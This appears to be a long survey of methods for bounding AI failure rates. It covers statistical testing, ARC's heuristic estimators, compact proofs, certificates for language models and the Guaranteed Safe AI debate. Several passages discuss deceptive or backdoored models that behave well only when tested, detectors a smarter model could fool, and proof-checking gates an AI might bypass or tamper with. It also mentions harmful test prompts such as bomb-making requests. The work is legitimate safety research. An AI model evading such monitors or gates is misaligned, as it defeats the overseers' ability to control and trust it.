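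### What ten thousand clean tests establish

Suppose a model passes n tests in a row, on inputs drawn independently from the distribution it will meet in use. If its true failure rate were p, it would pass them all with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so a long clean record makes a high failure rate implausible. The Clopper–Pearson interval, a statistical method from 1934, turns this into a limit. After n tests without a failure, as Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) explain in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, the upper end of the interval is

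1 − (α/2)^(1/n),

where 1 − α is the confidence. For 10,000 tests and 99 per cent confidence, this is 1 − 0.005^(1/10,000), or about 0.053 per cent. A model with a perfect record could therefore still fail some 530 times in a million uses. The confidence describes the method: if people used it repeatedly, at least 99 per cent of their intervals would contain the true rate.

The limit after n clean tests is roughly 5.3/n, so lowering it to one in a million takes 5.3 million of them. It holds only while the inputs in use come from the distribution the testers sampled, so it doesn't cover a model that misbehaves only after a later date.

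### Heuristic arguments

ARC's alternative is to reason from a model's structure, as in a proof, but to accept a best guess where no proof can be found. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) takes its main example from number theory. Twin primes are two primes that differ by 2. In 2022 nobody had proved that there are infinitely many, but it is easy to estimate how common they are. A random number near 10,000 is prime with probability about 1/ln 10,000, or 0.109. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent events, both would hold with probability 0.109², or about 0.012. So about one of the hundred numbers after 10,000 should begin a twin pair.

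There are actually four such pairs. Some of the difference is due to chance, and some to a connection that the estimate ignored. If x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Together, all the known corrections raise the estimate by about 30 per cent. Ignoring a connection can sometimes make the estimate completely wrong. The same reasoning predicts just as many pairs of primes that differ by 1, but the only such pair is 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even.

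Christiano, Neyman and Xu use the term *presumption of independence* for the default step of estimating the average of a product XY as the average of X times the average of Y, unless someone points out a connection between them. The two-unit network from earlier sections shows how this would work on a model. Its hidden values are h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂). Suppose both inputs are independent and uniformly random between −1 and 1, and the network fails if both hidden values exceed 1.5. Each does so with probability 1/32, so the default estimate of the failure rate is 1/1,024. But h₁ can exceed 1.5 only if x₂ is above 0.5, and h₂ only if x₂ is below −0.5. Once someone points this out, the estimate falls to zero. In this example the correction also proves that the network never fails, but a heuristic argument doesn't have to be a proof.

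Christiano and colleagues wanted a *heuristic estimator* that would always return a number, even where a verifier might have to answer "unknown". It would base the number on whatever arguments it had received and revise it when it received more. They listed six properties that a reasonable estimator should have, such as respecting proofs and ignoring irrelevant arguments, but knew of no estimator with all six. They also didn't expect every valid argument to improve an estimate. For example, if two connections cancel out, pointing out only one of them makes the estimate worse.

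An estimate of this kind can account for failures that no search would find. One example is the model described earlier, which misbehaves when a hash of its input is all zeros. Nobody knows how to find such an input for SHA-256, a standard hash function with a 256-bit output. But if its output bits behave like independent coin flips, a random input triggers the failure with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶, and the chance that at least one of all the 256-bit inputs triggers it is about 1 − 1/e, or 63 per cent. An estimator given a description of the trigger could use these figures without seeing a failure.

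### From estimates to training

ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes how such estimates might make a model safer. Let M be the model and C a *catastrophe detector*, a system that outputs 1 for a catastrophic answer and 0 for any other. Trainers would estimate the average of C(M(x)) over inputs x drawn from a distribution D. They would adjust D to raise this average, as an adversary would, and adjust M to lower it.

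Random sampling is very slow if catastrophes are rare. Suppose C outputs 1 only when three separate conditions hold, each with probability one in a million, and nothing in the model connects them. The probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to see one, but estimating the three probabilities separately and multiplying them takes only about three million runs.

The estimate relies on the three conditions being independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. This might happen in a deceptive model, because a single hidden trigger could cause all three. A heuristic estimate can understate the risk as well as overstate it, whereas a verifier's loose bound can only overstate it.

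ARC hopes to prevent such errors by finding the connection. It works on the assumption that any surprising regularity in a computation has a reason, which could be given to the estimator as an explanation. People wouldn't have to understand the explanation, which would be in a formal language and might be as large as the network. ARC also requires the estimator to be *mechanistic*, a term it has not defined precisely. Roughly, the estimator may never assume that unchecked behaviour resembles checked behaviour. Suppose a network takes n bits, the default estimate of its average output is 0, and it outputs 1 on each of 100 tested inputs. Sampling would give an estimate of 1, but a mechanistic estimator would give 100/2ⁿ, because it has no basis yet for treating the other inputs as similar. This rule is useful for a model that might behave well only while it is being tested.

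The scheme also has the same weakness as every learned specification. ARC acknowledges that a model smarter than the detector could fool it, and even a perfect estimate would then be for the wrong event.

### Rare outputs of small language models

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), a project Christiano advised, compared several ways of estimating how often a model's top choice for the next token is a particular rare one. Wu and Hilton used three small transformers, with one, two and four layers, and eight distributions of random text, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or sequences of English words. They ran each model 2³² times (about 4.3 billion) on each distribution to measure the true probabilities, then picked 256 tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could run the model only 2¹⁶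 times (65,536), so ordinary sampling would usually not produce the chosen token even once.

Two of the methods use *importance sampling*. They search for inputs that make the target token likely, sample mostly from those, and correct for the bias. For example, if the search makes an input 1,000 times more common, each occurrence of the target on that input counts as one thousandth of an occurrence. One method adjusts every position in the text separately, while the other changes one token at a time in a random walk, which lets it find combinations of tokens that matter together.

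The other two methods work even if the target output never appears in the samples. They record the model's internal values or output scores on ordinary inputs and extrapolate to the rare event. The more sophisticated one, *quadratic logit decomposition*, splits the final internal values into two uncorrelated parts and assumes that these are independent, so it can pair each recorded first part with each recorded second part. From 2¹⁶ runs this gives up to 2³² artificial combinations, enough for a few examples of an event with a probability of one in a billion. The simpler one fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score.

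Wu and Hilton scored an estimate q of a true probability p by

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1,

which is zero when the two are equal. An estimate 100 times too low scores about 94, while one 100 times too high scores only 3.6, so the measure mainly penalises missed danger. Both importance-sampling methods did better than quadratic logit decomposition, which did better than the bell curve. The bell curve was barely better than giving the same number for every token. Position-by-position search worked best on the smaller models and the random walk on the larger ones. Because many raw estimates were exactly zero, for which this measure is undefined, Wu and Hilton first rescaled each method's estimates using the true probabilities of other tokens. An auditor of a real model wouldn't have those.

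The ranking was discouraging for ARC's approach, since importance sampling depends on finding failures. Training a model to lower an importance-sampling estimate is essentially adversarial training, and it fails when the trigger is too hard to find. Wu and Hilton remained more interested in extrapolation because it might lower the risk of failures that no adversary can produce. They also noted that the experiment was far from real dangers, because a developer can filter out a single unwanted token, but a harmful plan may unfold over a long series of outputs.

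*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, a July 2026 follow-up, reports that importance sampling often finds no triggering input for the rarest targets and returns zero, while extrapolation tends to overestimate. The overestimates arise because two parts can be uncorrelated without being independent, and occasional extreme internal values in language models link them. The paper introduces a new family of scoring rules and breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, an event with a probability of one in a billion could be the last of nine stages that each have a one-in-ten chance given the previous stage.

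Each of these methods gives an estimate for one specified distribution of inputs, with no proved limit on the error for a given model, so none of them provides a certificate.

### Estimates that beat sampling

In 2025, ARC set the more definite goal of estimating a network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling does with the same amount of computation. Its *matching sampling principle* is the conjecture that this is possible for every type of network, if the estimator receives a suitable explanation of the network. By the end of the year, ARC had made progress on networks with random weights and on a two-layer network with one trained layer.

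*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) solves part of the problem for fully connected networks with random weights and Gaussian inputs. Its algorithm computes a statistical description of each layer's values from the description of the previous layer, without running the network on any input. Interval bound propagation computes limits on each layer's values in a similar way.

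The two-unit network's average output is simple enough to compute by hand. If x₁ and x₂ are independent Gaussian inputs with mean 0 and variance 1, then x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ are both Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 2. The ReLU of each has an average of 1/√π, or about 0.564, so the average of y = h₁ + h₂ is about 1.128. Sampling would need about 14,000 runs to reach a typical error of 0.01.

In deeper networks, the values that leave a ReLU are no longer Gaussian, so the algorithm tracks *cumulants*, a series of statistics that begins with means, variances and covariances. Higher cumulants measure how far a distribution departs from a Gaussian. Tracking more of them takes more computation but makes the estimate more accurate if the network is wide enough.

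Wu and colleagues proved that, for a fixed number of layers, the best version can match sampling's accuracy with a speedup proportional to the network's width. The theorem applies to polynomial activation functions and small error targets. Its accuracy is averaged over random choices of weights, so the theorem doesn't limit the error for any single network. In experiments with ReLU networks 256 units wide, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the versions that tracked the most cumulants did worse than sampling.

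The advantage was greater for rare events. In one test, the event was a final value above 3, and there was enough computation for 5,695 sampling runs. Sampling is worse than guessing zero when the event's probability is below about one in 5,695. With similar computation, Wu and colleagues estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than that with a relative error of under 30 per cent. So on these networks, at least, reasoning from the weights gave probability estimates for failures that testing would almost certainly have missed.

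However, counting arithmetic operations makes the method look faster than it is. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* says that it often takes longer than sampling on actual hardware, because ARC did not seriously try to optimise it. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* reports that related methods also compete with sampling on several mathematical problems, such as estimating what share of true/false assignments satisfy a random 3-SAT formula.

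Random networks do nothing useful, so the algorithm still has to be extended to trained ones. Training creates connections that the algorithm doesn't yet account for. ARC compares its plan to a proof by induction, in which random networks are the base case and each step of training requires an update to the explanation. So far, ARC has part of the base case but no inductive step. Christiano's 2018 sketch of verified amplification also used induction, but it lacked a base case.

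One reason to follow the whole of training is that the finished weights may not be enough to explain what a network does. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. If a network were scrambled this way, no practical analysis of the weights alone could explain it. In 2026 a researcher at ARC described the centre's ideas for recording structure during training as half-baked, and said that repeated failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag". ARC had also spent little time on how to handle real data, which doesn't follow a known formula, or on what behaviour to count as good. That year ARC opened a public contest, with at least $100,000 in prizes, to improve the estimates for random networks, starting with eight hidden layers. It acknowledged that its methods break down as networks get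 deeper.

### Compact proofs

Other researchers still wrote proofs, but of weaker claims. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proved lower bounds on the accuracy of small transformers at Max-of-K, the task of outputting the largest of K numbers.

There is always one long proof of a network's accuracy on such a task: run it on every possible input and count the correct answers. A *compact* proof takes less computation, which requires knowing something about how the network works. Consider an idealised network that reads four numbers between 0 and 63. It gives each number t a score s(t) that increases with t, converts the scores into attention weights with a softmax, and outputs the number with the most total weight. There are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million. But if the largest number is m and appears once,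 its strongest possible rival is three copies of m − 1. The network is therefore right on every such input if

s(m) − s(m − 1) > ln 3,

and repeated copies of m only help. Checking this for each m from 1 to 63 takes 63 comparisons and settles all 16.8 million inputs.

Suppose the gap between s(62) and s(63) is 0.9, which is less than ln 3 (about 1.1), while all the other gaps are large enough. The network fails only when the input is one 63 and three 62s, which can happen in four orders. The short proof doesn't distinguish these from other inputs containing a 63, so it can't certify any of the 6.1 per cent of inputs that contain one, and the proved accuracy is only 93.9 per cent. A longer proof that counts the 62s would raise this to 99.99998 per cent. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out this tension between tight bounds and compact proofs.

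Gross and colleagues created 102 computer-assisted proof strategies and applied them to networks trained from 151 random starting points, using four values of K. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds. In the AXRP podcast episode *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (2025), Gross discussed using proofs to test whether interpretability works. An explanation that merely sounds convincing won't shorten a proof. A wrong explanation can weaken a proof's bound but can't make it false, whereas it could make a heuristic estimate wrong.

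The guarantee covers the whole input distribution with no statistical uncertainty, but it applies only to an average. It would be a worst-case guarantee only if the bound were exactly 100 per cent.

The main obstacle to larger networks is what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless errors. An explanation accounts for most of what the weights do and leaves small, irregular remainders. Suppose 1,000 remainders each change a score by up to 0.01 in either direction. If their signs are effectively random, they mostly cancel out, and the total is typically no more than about 0.3. Without checking that they cancel, a proof has to use the worst-case total of 10. The bounds for the next layer build on this looser one and must also cover that layer's remainders.

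Heuristic arguments avoid this problem because the presumption of independence lets the estimator treat the remainders as random and use 0.3, but they don't rule out the case in which the remainders all point the same way. ARC supported the compact-proofs project, and its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes ARC's research as an attempt to combine interpretability with formal verification, using mathematical explanations instead of natural-language ones.

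Later work extended compact proofs to transformers that do modular addition (arithmetic that wraps around like the hours on a clock) and to more general group operations. These proofs gave informative bounds, and more detailed explanations again improved them. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), the key bottleneck for larger models is that researchers have had to write such proofs by hand. The paper explores *crosscoders*, tools that describe several layers using one shared set of features. If each layer were described with separate features, a proof would also have to connect them.

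*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) instead proves properties of one part of a mechanism in pretrained transformers. Interpretability researchers often identify what an attention head does by looking at single inputs. This method proves that, at every point in a small region around an input, a head keeps attending to the same few tokens or keeps enough of its attention on the relevant ones. The proof covers only where the head attends, so it doesn't by itself guarantee the model's answer, and it doesn't apply to inputs outside the region.

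### Statistical certificates for language models

The guarantees available for today's large language models mostly come from sampling. These models choose each token at random from a distribution, so the same prompt can produce both harmless and harmful answers. Nazeri and colleagues therefore fix one prompt and ask how likely a harmful answer is. They classify answers as harmful or harmless using an *oracle*, which may be a list of forbidden words, another model or a person.

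The main contribution of Nazeri and colleagues is a lower limit on the probability of a harmful answer that doesn't depend on statistics. The possible answers form a tree that branches at every token, and the model supplies the probability of each branch. Suppose an answer begins with a token of probability 0.001, continues with one of probability 0.01, and then reaches a forbidden word with probability 0.5. The chance of a harmful answer is then at least 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.5, or five in a million, whatever the rest of the tree contains. Each further harmful branch raises the limit. To find such branches quickly, they follow the ones where the model's internal values most resemble those for known harmful answers. If this resemblance is a poor guide, the limit will be low but still correct.

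They tested the method with only about 1,000 generated tokens per setting. The table compares the method's results with the Clopper–Pearson upper limit at 95 per cent confidence. *Temperature* controls how often the model picks less likely tokens.

| Model and request | Proved lower limit, temperature 0.2 | Proved lower limit, temperature 1.0 | Upper limit from sampling, temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
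| Llama 3.2 3B, ingredients for a bomb | 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, software for breaking into Wi-Fi | 4 × 10⁻²⁸ | 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 9.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, ways to rob a bank | 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 10.2% |
| Phi-4, explosive ingredients for peaceful use | 0 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 26.4% |

Sampling found no harmful answers in any of these cases, so its lower limit was always zero. The new method proved that harmful answers were possible in all but one. The probability of a harmful answer to the bomb request could still be anywhere from four in ten million to about 5 per cent. More sampling would lower the upper limit, which was high because the budget allowed only about 70 answers, or about 12 for Phi-4.

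A safety claim needs the upper limit, because the proved lower limit can show that a model is unsafe, much as a counterexample does, but never that it is safe. The upper limit still depends on sampling and on the oracle. In the bomb experiment, the oracle looked for three chemical names, so it would have missed a dangerous answer that used none of them. Both limits apply to one prompt at one temperature, and Nazeri and colleagues leave distributions of prompts to future work.

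In *Lumos*, Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) provide a programming language for describing such distributions. A developer builds a graph of related ideas or questions and specifies how to turn random parts of it into prompts. To test long conversations, for example, the developer might link harmful questions that have similar meanings, so that a random path through the graph gives a conversation that moves naturally from one question to the next. Lumos samples prompts independently, as the Clopper–Pearson method requires, and calculates bounds on how often the model behaves well. The researchers set traditional verification aside partly because of its limits on large models and partly because it needs access to weights that many companies keep private.

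The results show with high confidence that Qwen-VL, a model that reads both images and text, gives safe and correct responses at most 10 per cent of the time in driving scenes with right turns in the rain. They also show with 95 per cent confidence that Qwen-3 (4B), a small language model, has at least a 24 per cent chance of revealing private email information under adversarial prompts. In the privacy test, a separate verifier called Beaver covered the model's whole distribution of answers to each prompt, so only the prompts had to be sampled.

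Both results are strong evidence of a problem, because it takes few samples to establish that a failure is common. Establishing that failures are rare takes far more. To certify with 95 per cent confidence that a model is safe on at least 99 per cent of prompts, a tester needs 368 prompts without a single failure, and even then the model could fail on 10,000 prompts in a million. The certificate also covers only the distribution of prompts that the developer wrote. An attacker who finds one prompt that works can send it repeatedly, and the model may then fail nearly every time even though the certificate is valid.

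## 2023 to 2026: proposals for guaranteed safe AI and their critics

From 2023, several researchers returned to proof as a way to control powerful AI, but most of them proposed proving things about a network's outputs rather than the network itself. The network can be large and opaque, but it has to supply a proof with each action or program it offers, and a small trusted checker has to accept the proof before anything runs. This avoids the limits on network size, but harm is still difficult to define formally, and someone also has to describe mathematically how each action would affect the world, which is a further difficulty.

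### Proof search by untrusted machines

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) rely on the fact that checking a proof can be much easier than finding one. The number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length, so finding the right one can be extremely hard. By contrast, a checker for the proof system Metamath takes only 300 lines of Python, and its running time grows in proportion to the length of the proof. People therefore don't have to trust the AI that found the proof, because a correct checker would reject a false one, though a hostile AI could still withhold a proof.

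Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Omohundro, an AI researcher, expected AI to make the search practical. By their account, a program from OpenAI proved 56.5 per cent of Metamath's theorems in 2020, and one from Meta proved 82.6 per cent in 2022. Splitting a proof into parts also greatly reduces the number of candidates to search. With two choices for each symbol, a proof of 100 symbols has about 10³⁰ candidates, while two separate proofs of 50 symbols have about 2 × 10¹⁵ in total.

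Tegmark and Omohundro want hardware to enforce the results. A graphics processor would run only code that carries a proof of its safety, and a DNA synthesiser or a drone would act only after checking a proof. Someone who wanted to spread an engineered virus would then have to get past separate checks to design, make and release it. This works only if manufacturers everywhere build the checks into their machines, so Tegmark and Omohundro call for global standards.

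They also didn't expect the most powerful deployed systems to be neural networks. In their view, networks are good at learning because training can improve them in small steps, but once a network has learned an algorithm, ordinary code can run it just as well. An AI could write that code directly, or a second AI could extract it from the network's weights. *Provably Safe AI*, a talk on this approach, describes a toy example in which a network learned to add numbers from examples and an automatic tool turned what it had learned into a Python program. The researchers then used the verification language Dafny to prove that the program adds any numbers correctly.

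This is safe even if the tool misreads the network, because the proof would fail for a faulty program and nobody would run it. But the proof needs an exact specification, which exists for addition but not for recognising a stop sign. Tegmark (2025), in a talk with the same title, conjectured that the share of a network's knowledge that people can extract grows with its intelligence. An example as simple as addition is little evidence for this. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, doubts that explicit software will outperform machine learning at what machine learning does best. If he is right, some useful abilities will remain in networks that nobody can replace with verified code.

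Tegmark and Omohundro call their approach the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence, but their argument doesn't fully support this claim. By Gödel's completeness theorem, anything true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. Because computers have finitely many states, Tegmark and Omohundro conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a powerful AI may find. This is correct for a finite machine that the axioms describe completely, but the proof may have to cover every possible state and so be too long to write. Failing to find a proof therefore doesn't show that there is a flaw. The argument does support the more modest claim that without a proof, people may be unable to rule out a flaw, and an intelligent adversary will look for one.

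### World model, specification and verifier

In May 2024, a group of 17 researchers published a broader framework. They included Tegmark, Omohundro, the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Clark Barrett, one of the creators of Reluplex. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, define a *guaranteed safe* system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee, which comes from three components:

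- A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* establishes how far the system meets the specification, according to the world model.

Because of the world model, the guarantee can cover outcomes, such as whether a drone hits anyone, as well as the network's outputs.

Dalrymple and colleagues want the model to include two kinds of uncertainty. Some events, such as the failure of a well-tested motor, have known odds. For others, such as what a bystander will do, the model may give only a range of possibilities, and the proof then has to hold for all of them.

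"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks versions of each component by how much safety each version would provide if it worked, not by how feasible it is.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Trained black-box simulator | Human judges' intuitions | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | Learned generator of causal models, tested against human-made ones | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | Standard set of tests |
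| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Handwritten rules for a few simple properties | Randomised tests built from templates |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physical laws | Logical formulas with learned components for human concepts | Automated search for failures |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | AI-written rules made of parts that people have audited | The same search, also using internal states |
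| 6 | – | Handwritten rules for comprehensive properties | Sampling that would cover every input if it ran for ever |
| 7 | – | Everything people might want, in all contexts | The same, starting where failures seem likeliest |
| 8 | – | – | The same, with a known limit on what remains unchecked |
| 9 | – | – | Proved upper bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | – | – | The same, with a proof short enough for people to follow |

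Dalrymple and colleagues say that strong guarantees require a verifier at level 8 or above. However, their definition includes methods that would reach the right answer only with unlimited computation. A system could therefore count as "guaranteed safe" while the risk its developers report is still an estimate. A high level for one component can't make up for a low level in another. For example, a level 9 proof that uses a level 1 simulator applies to the simulator, which may not represent the world accurately.

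Some of the paper's examples are much closer to a formal specification than others. For software that translates code from one programming language to another, the new program must behave the same as the old one and must not contain certain security flaws. For a medical adviser, the specification is to diagnose diseases precisely and recommend effective treatments, which nobody has yet expressed mathematically.

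An appendix offers a formal definition of harm. An action causes harm if the outcome is worse than a default level and a different action would have led to a better outcome. Suppose outcomes are scored from 0 to 1 and the default is 0.6. If a patient follows the adviser's recommendation and ends up at 0.4, when other advice would have led to 0.9, the recommendation caused harm. With a default of 0.3, it would not have. To apply the definition, someone still has to choose the default, score every outcome and predict what would have happened otherwise. Dalrymple and colleagues call it a starting point and acknowledge that using it in a complex world model would be challenging.

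### From the network to its proposals

Christiano had wanted a proof that a model behaves acceptably on every input. Dalrymple and colleagues say that a guarantee can instead cover the AI's output, and would then hold even if nobody can interpret the AI. In their approach, the verifier has to approve any output before it affects the world. Goldhaber and Omohundro (2024), in *Provably Safe AI*, similarly describe the aim as verifying "the plans and actions of AIs".

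This makes the proof much easier, because a proof about an action has to cover only the present situation and what might follow from it, rather than every situation in the network's specification, including ones that never arise. If no proof is found in time, the system doesn't act, or a simpler backup takes over.

The framework still allows for verifying networks. In its formal definition, the verifier examines a *policy*, a rule that chooses actions based on everything the system has observed and done so far, and a policy can be a neural network. In the section on verifiers, Dalrymple and colleagues recommend simplified descriptions of networks that are easier to analyse, proofs that treat a system's components separately, and the use of formal methods during training. They note in a footnote that checks made before deployment and checks made while the system runs both count. They also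 mention extracting a readable policy from a network and proving its safety directly, but they class this as an alternative to their framework because it has no separate world model. They expect the world model to often be simpler than the policy, as the rules of chess are simpler than a program that plays chess well.

The two versions are compatible if the policy includes the check. The combined policy carries out the AI's proposal if its proof is valid and otherwise uses the backup. Proving this policy safe requires facts about the checker, the backup and the world model, but none about the network. Developers could then replace the network with a more powerful one without having to prove the policy safe again, as long as the new network could not bypass the check.

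By early 2025, prominent supporters had given up on proofs about large networks. Hatfield-Dodds had argued that even a network with a few billion parameters is far too large for formal tools. Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the framework, largely agreed in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) and said that the approach doesn't seek guarantees about large AI models. In a comment on the reply, Omohundro agreed that bounding the behaviour of transformers is unlikely to be practical, and said this was why the proposals focus on "gatekeepers" between a network and the world.

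### A gate on a reservoir

Suppose an AI controls the pump that fills a small reservoir, which overflows at 10 metres. Every hour, the AI proposes to pump in enough water to raise the level by u metres. In the world model, customers lower the level by 0 to 0.5 metres an hour, with no probabilities assigned within that range, and rain raises it by at most 0.2 metres an hour, except with a probability of one in a million.

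If the level is now h, the worst ordinary case is that customers use nothing and the rain adds 0.2 metres. The gate therefore approves a proposal only if

h + u + 0.2 ≤ 10.

When the level is 9.5 metres, it rejects u = 0.4, because the level could reach 10.1 metres, and approves u = 0.2, which keeps the level at or below 9.9 metres. The proof takes two additions, regardless of the AI's size.

The gate checks only the next hour, so the system also needs a safe backup for whatever comes after. Suppose the backup stops the pump and opens a drain that removes 0.3 metres an hour. The level then falls even if rain adds 0.2 metres in that hour. Ammann describes a similar design, in which an advanced controller may act as long as a simpler, verified one could still recover the system.

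A small hourly risk adds up. A year has 8,760 hours, so the chance of an overflow during the year is at most about 0.9 per cent. Over 50 years, the same calculation gives an upper limit of 44 per cent, which would be unacceptable for most dams.

The model could also be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a simple allowance for this. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that is proved safe within the model for n steps will be safe in the real world with probability at least

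(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε is one in a million per hour, this is 99.1 per cent over a year. Adding the remaining 0.9 per cent to the 0.9 per cent risk within the model gives a total risk of at most about 1.8 per cent.

But ε is hard to know. A model that erred on average once in a million hours would still have a 1 per cent chance of running for about 4.6 million hours without an error. Showing with 99 per cent confidence that a model errs less often than that would therefore take that many error-free hours of observation, or about 525 years. Established physics and tests of the separate parts can replace some of this evidence, but the framework has still moved much of the testing from the network to the world model.

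For the bound to hold at a real reservoir, all of the following must be true, or the proof must allow for the exceptions:

- The gauge shows the true level.
- The pump delivers the approved amount, and nothing else fills the reservoir.
- The rainfall figure holds for future weather as well as for past records.
- The backup drain works when needed.
- The checker is correct, and the AI can't bypass it or tamper with it.
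- Overflow is the only harm that matters. A reservoir full of contaminated water would also satisfy the specification.

The value of ε must also hold for the actions this AI chooses. Suppose the pump jams at full power after several hours of switching between full power and off, and the model omits this because human operators never run it that way. The model might have a perfect record under human control, but an AI searching for the cheapest schedule could choose this pattern, and the gate would approve every step until the pump jammed.

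### Proofs about models and guarantees about the world

The most detailed criticism was *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, August 2024). Dickson first objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols, while the dangers are in the physical world. For example, engineers used a formal tool to check that the software of the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars in 2021 was free of certain internal faults, but the check did not cover the landing itself or a defective transistor. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for only about 20 per cent of the risk. Self-driving cars also come without proofs that they won't crash, despite enormous investment.

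Ammann accepts that the guarantees are about a model but replies that a model can be true without being exact. For example, it might give only an upper limit of 50 degrees for a temperature. The proof in the reservoir example works even though the model doesn't predict how much water customers will use. But like the interval bounds for neural networks, such a model can be too loose to be useful. For example, a self-driving car that had to be safe whatever nearby people did could never drive.

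Ammann also recommends monitoring the system while it runs and switching to the backup if observations contradict the model. Hatfield-Dodds commented that monitoring is an excellent idea but would be pointless if people really had a guarantee. This overstates the point, because the guarantee depends on the model and monitoring can reveal that the model is wrong. But the warning has to come early enough to prevent the harm. There may still be time to open the drain after a monitor detects the jammed pump, but detecting a virus after its release may be too late.

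Dickson also accuses the proponents of promising failure rates of zero. This is a fair reading of some passages in Tegmark and Omohundro's paper, where they write that an AI can't do what is provably impossible. It fits the 2024 framework less well, since that framework explicitly allows bounds on the probability of harm. But a bound of one in a million means little if nobody knows whether the model is wrong that rarely.

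In an older version of the objection, quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel warned that a safety proof based on current physics might lose its relevance when physicists next revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that current theories are accurate in the conditions where AI systems operate, and that a specification can require a system to stay within those conditions. Ammann further limits the approach to systems that can't discover new physical principles by computation alone. With that limit, the objection is minor. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge the more serious problem that even with a perfect theory of physics, no one could tell whether a molecule is poisonous without detailed facts about human cells.

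They also argue that any approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage because outsiders can examine and challenge explicit assumptions, but making an assumption explicit doesn't make it more likely to be true.

### Viruses, people and missing data

Dickson's next two objections are that the most serious threats are too complex to model and that nobody has the data such models would need. Dalrymple and colleagues had proposed an AI that verifies, for any given DNA sequence, that the risk of harmful uses stays below a set bound. Dickson argues that predicting precisely how a new virus affects people would require simulating a whole human body for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of its kind covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell, and the human body has about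 36 trillion cells. As for data, scientists at Google needed 1.4 petabytes to map a millionth of a human brain, so a whole brain would take 1.4 million petabytes at that rate.

Ammann replies that safety doesn't require such precision. To guarantee that a virus can't infect people, it would be enough to check each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells and show that no pair lets the virus in. The check would also reject some useful gene therapies, but that would be acceptable for the sake of caution.

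This largely answers the demand for a simulated body. It doesn't yet provide a guarantee, because the predictions about proteins would need proven limits on their errors, and Ammann concedes that the wider plan is too hard for current capabilities. It also covers only one route to harm, and Dickson mentions another, in which someone uses the gene-editing tool CRISPR to insert a harmful sequence directly into human cells.

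Omohundro gives a much simpler answer, in which a biosafety board would list the permitted sequences and the proof would show only that a synthesiser can't make anything else. He denies that the 2023 paper proposed an automatic test of which sequences are safe. But the paper says that AI for biochemical design would not produce designs "unless they were provably safe for humans", so the critics had reason to read it that way. Proving that a synthesiser follows a list is far more realistic, because checking whether a sequence is on the list requires no biology. The board would still have to make the biological judgement, and it could approve a dangerous sequence or overlook that someone could join two harmless ones into a harmful one.

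People are harder to model than viruses, and Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both readable and highly accurate. They suggest allowing for a range of possible behaviour instead. They also argue that if an AI can plan reliably enough to threaten humanity, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But a verifier needs a model that is accurate about every action it approves, not just about the one plan an attacker chooses, and ideally one that people can understand.

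### Language and hidden messages

Some of Dickson's examples concern chatbots, and nobody can predict where a person will repeat a chatbot's answer or whom it will mislead. Ammann concedes this case and calls language too open a domain for formal safety specifications. The approach suits areas that scientists understand well, such as electrical grids, supply chains and some research processes.

This concession matters greatly to anyone who hoped to revive Christiano's plan. The models in that plan answer questions and advise people, so their outputs are mostly language. A gate could check a pumping schedule that such a model proposes, but not its advice on whether to build the reservoir.

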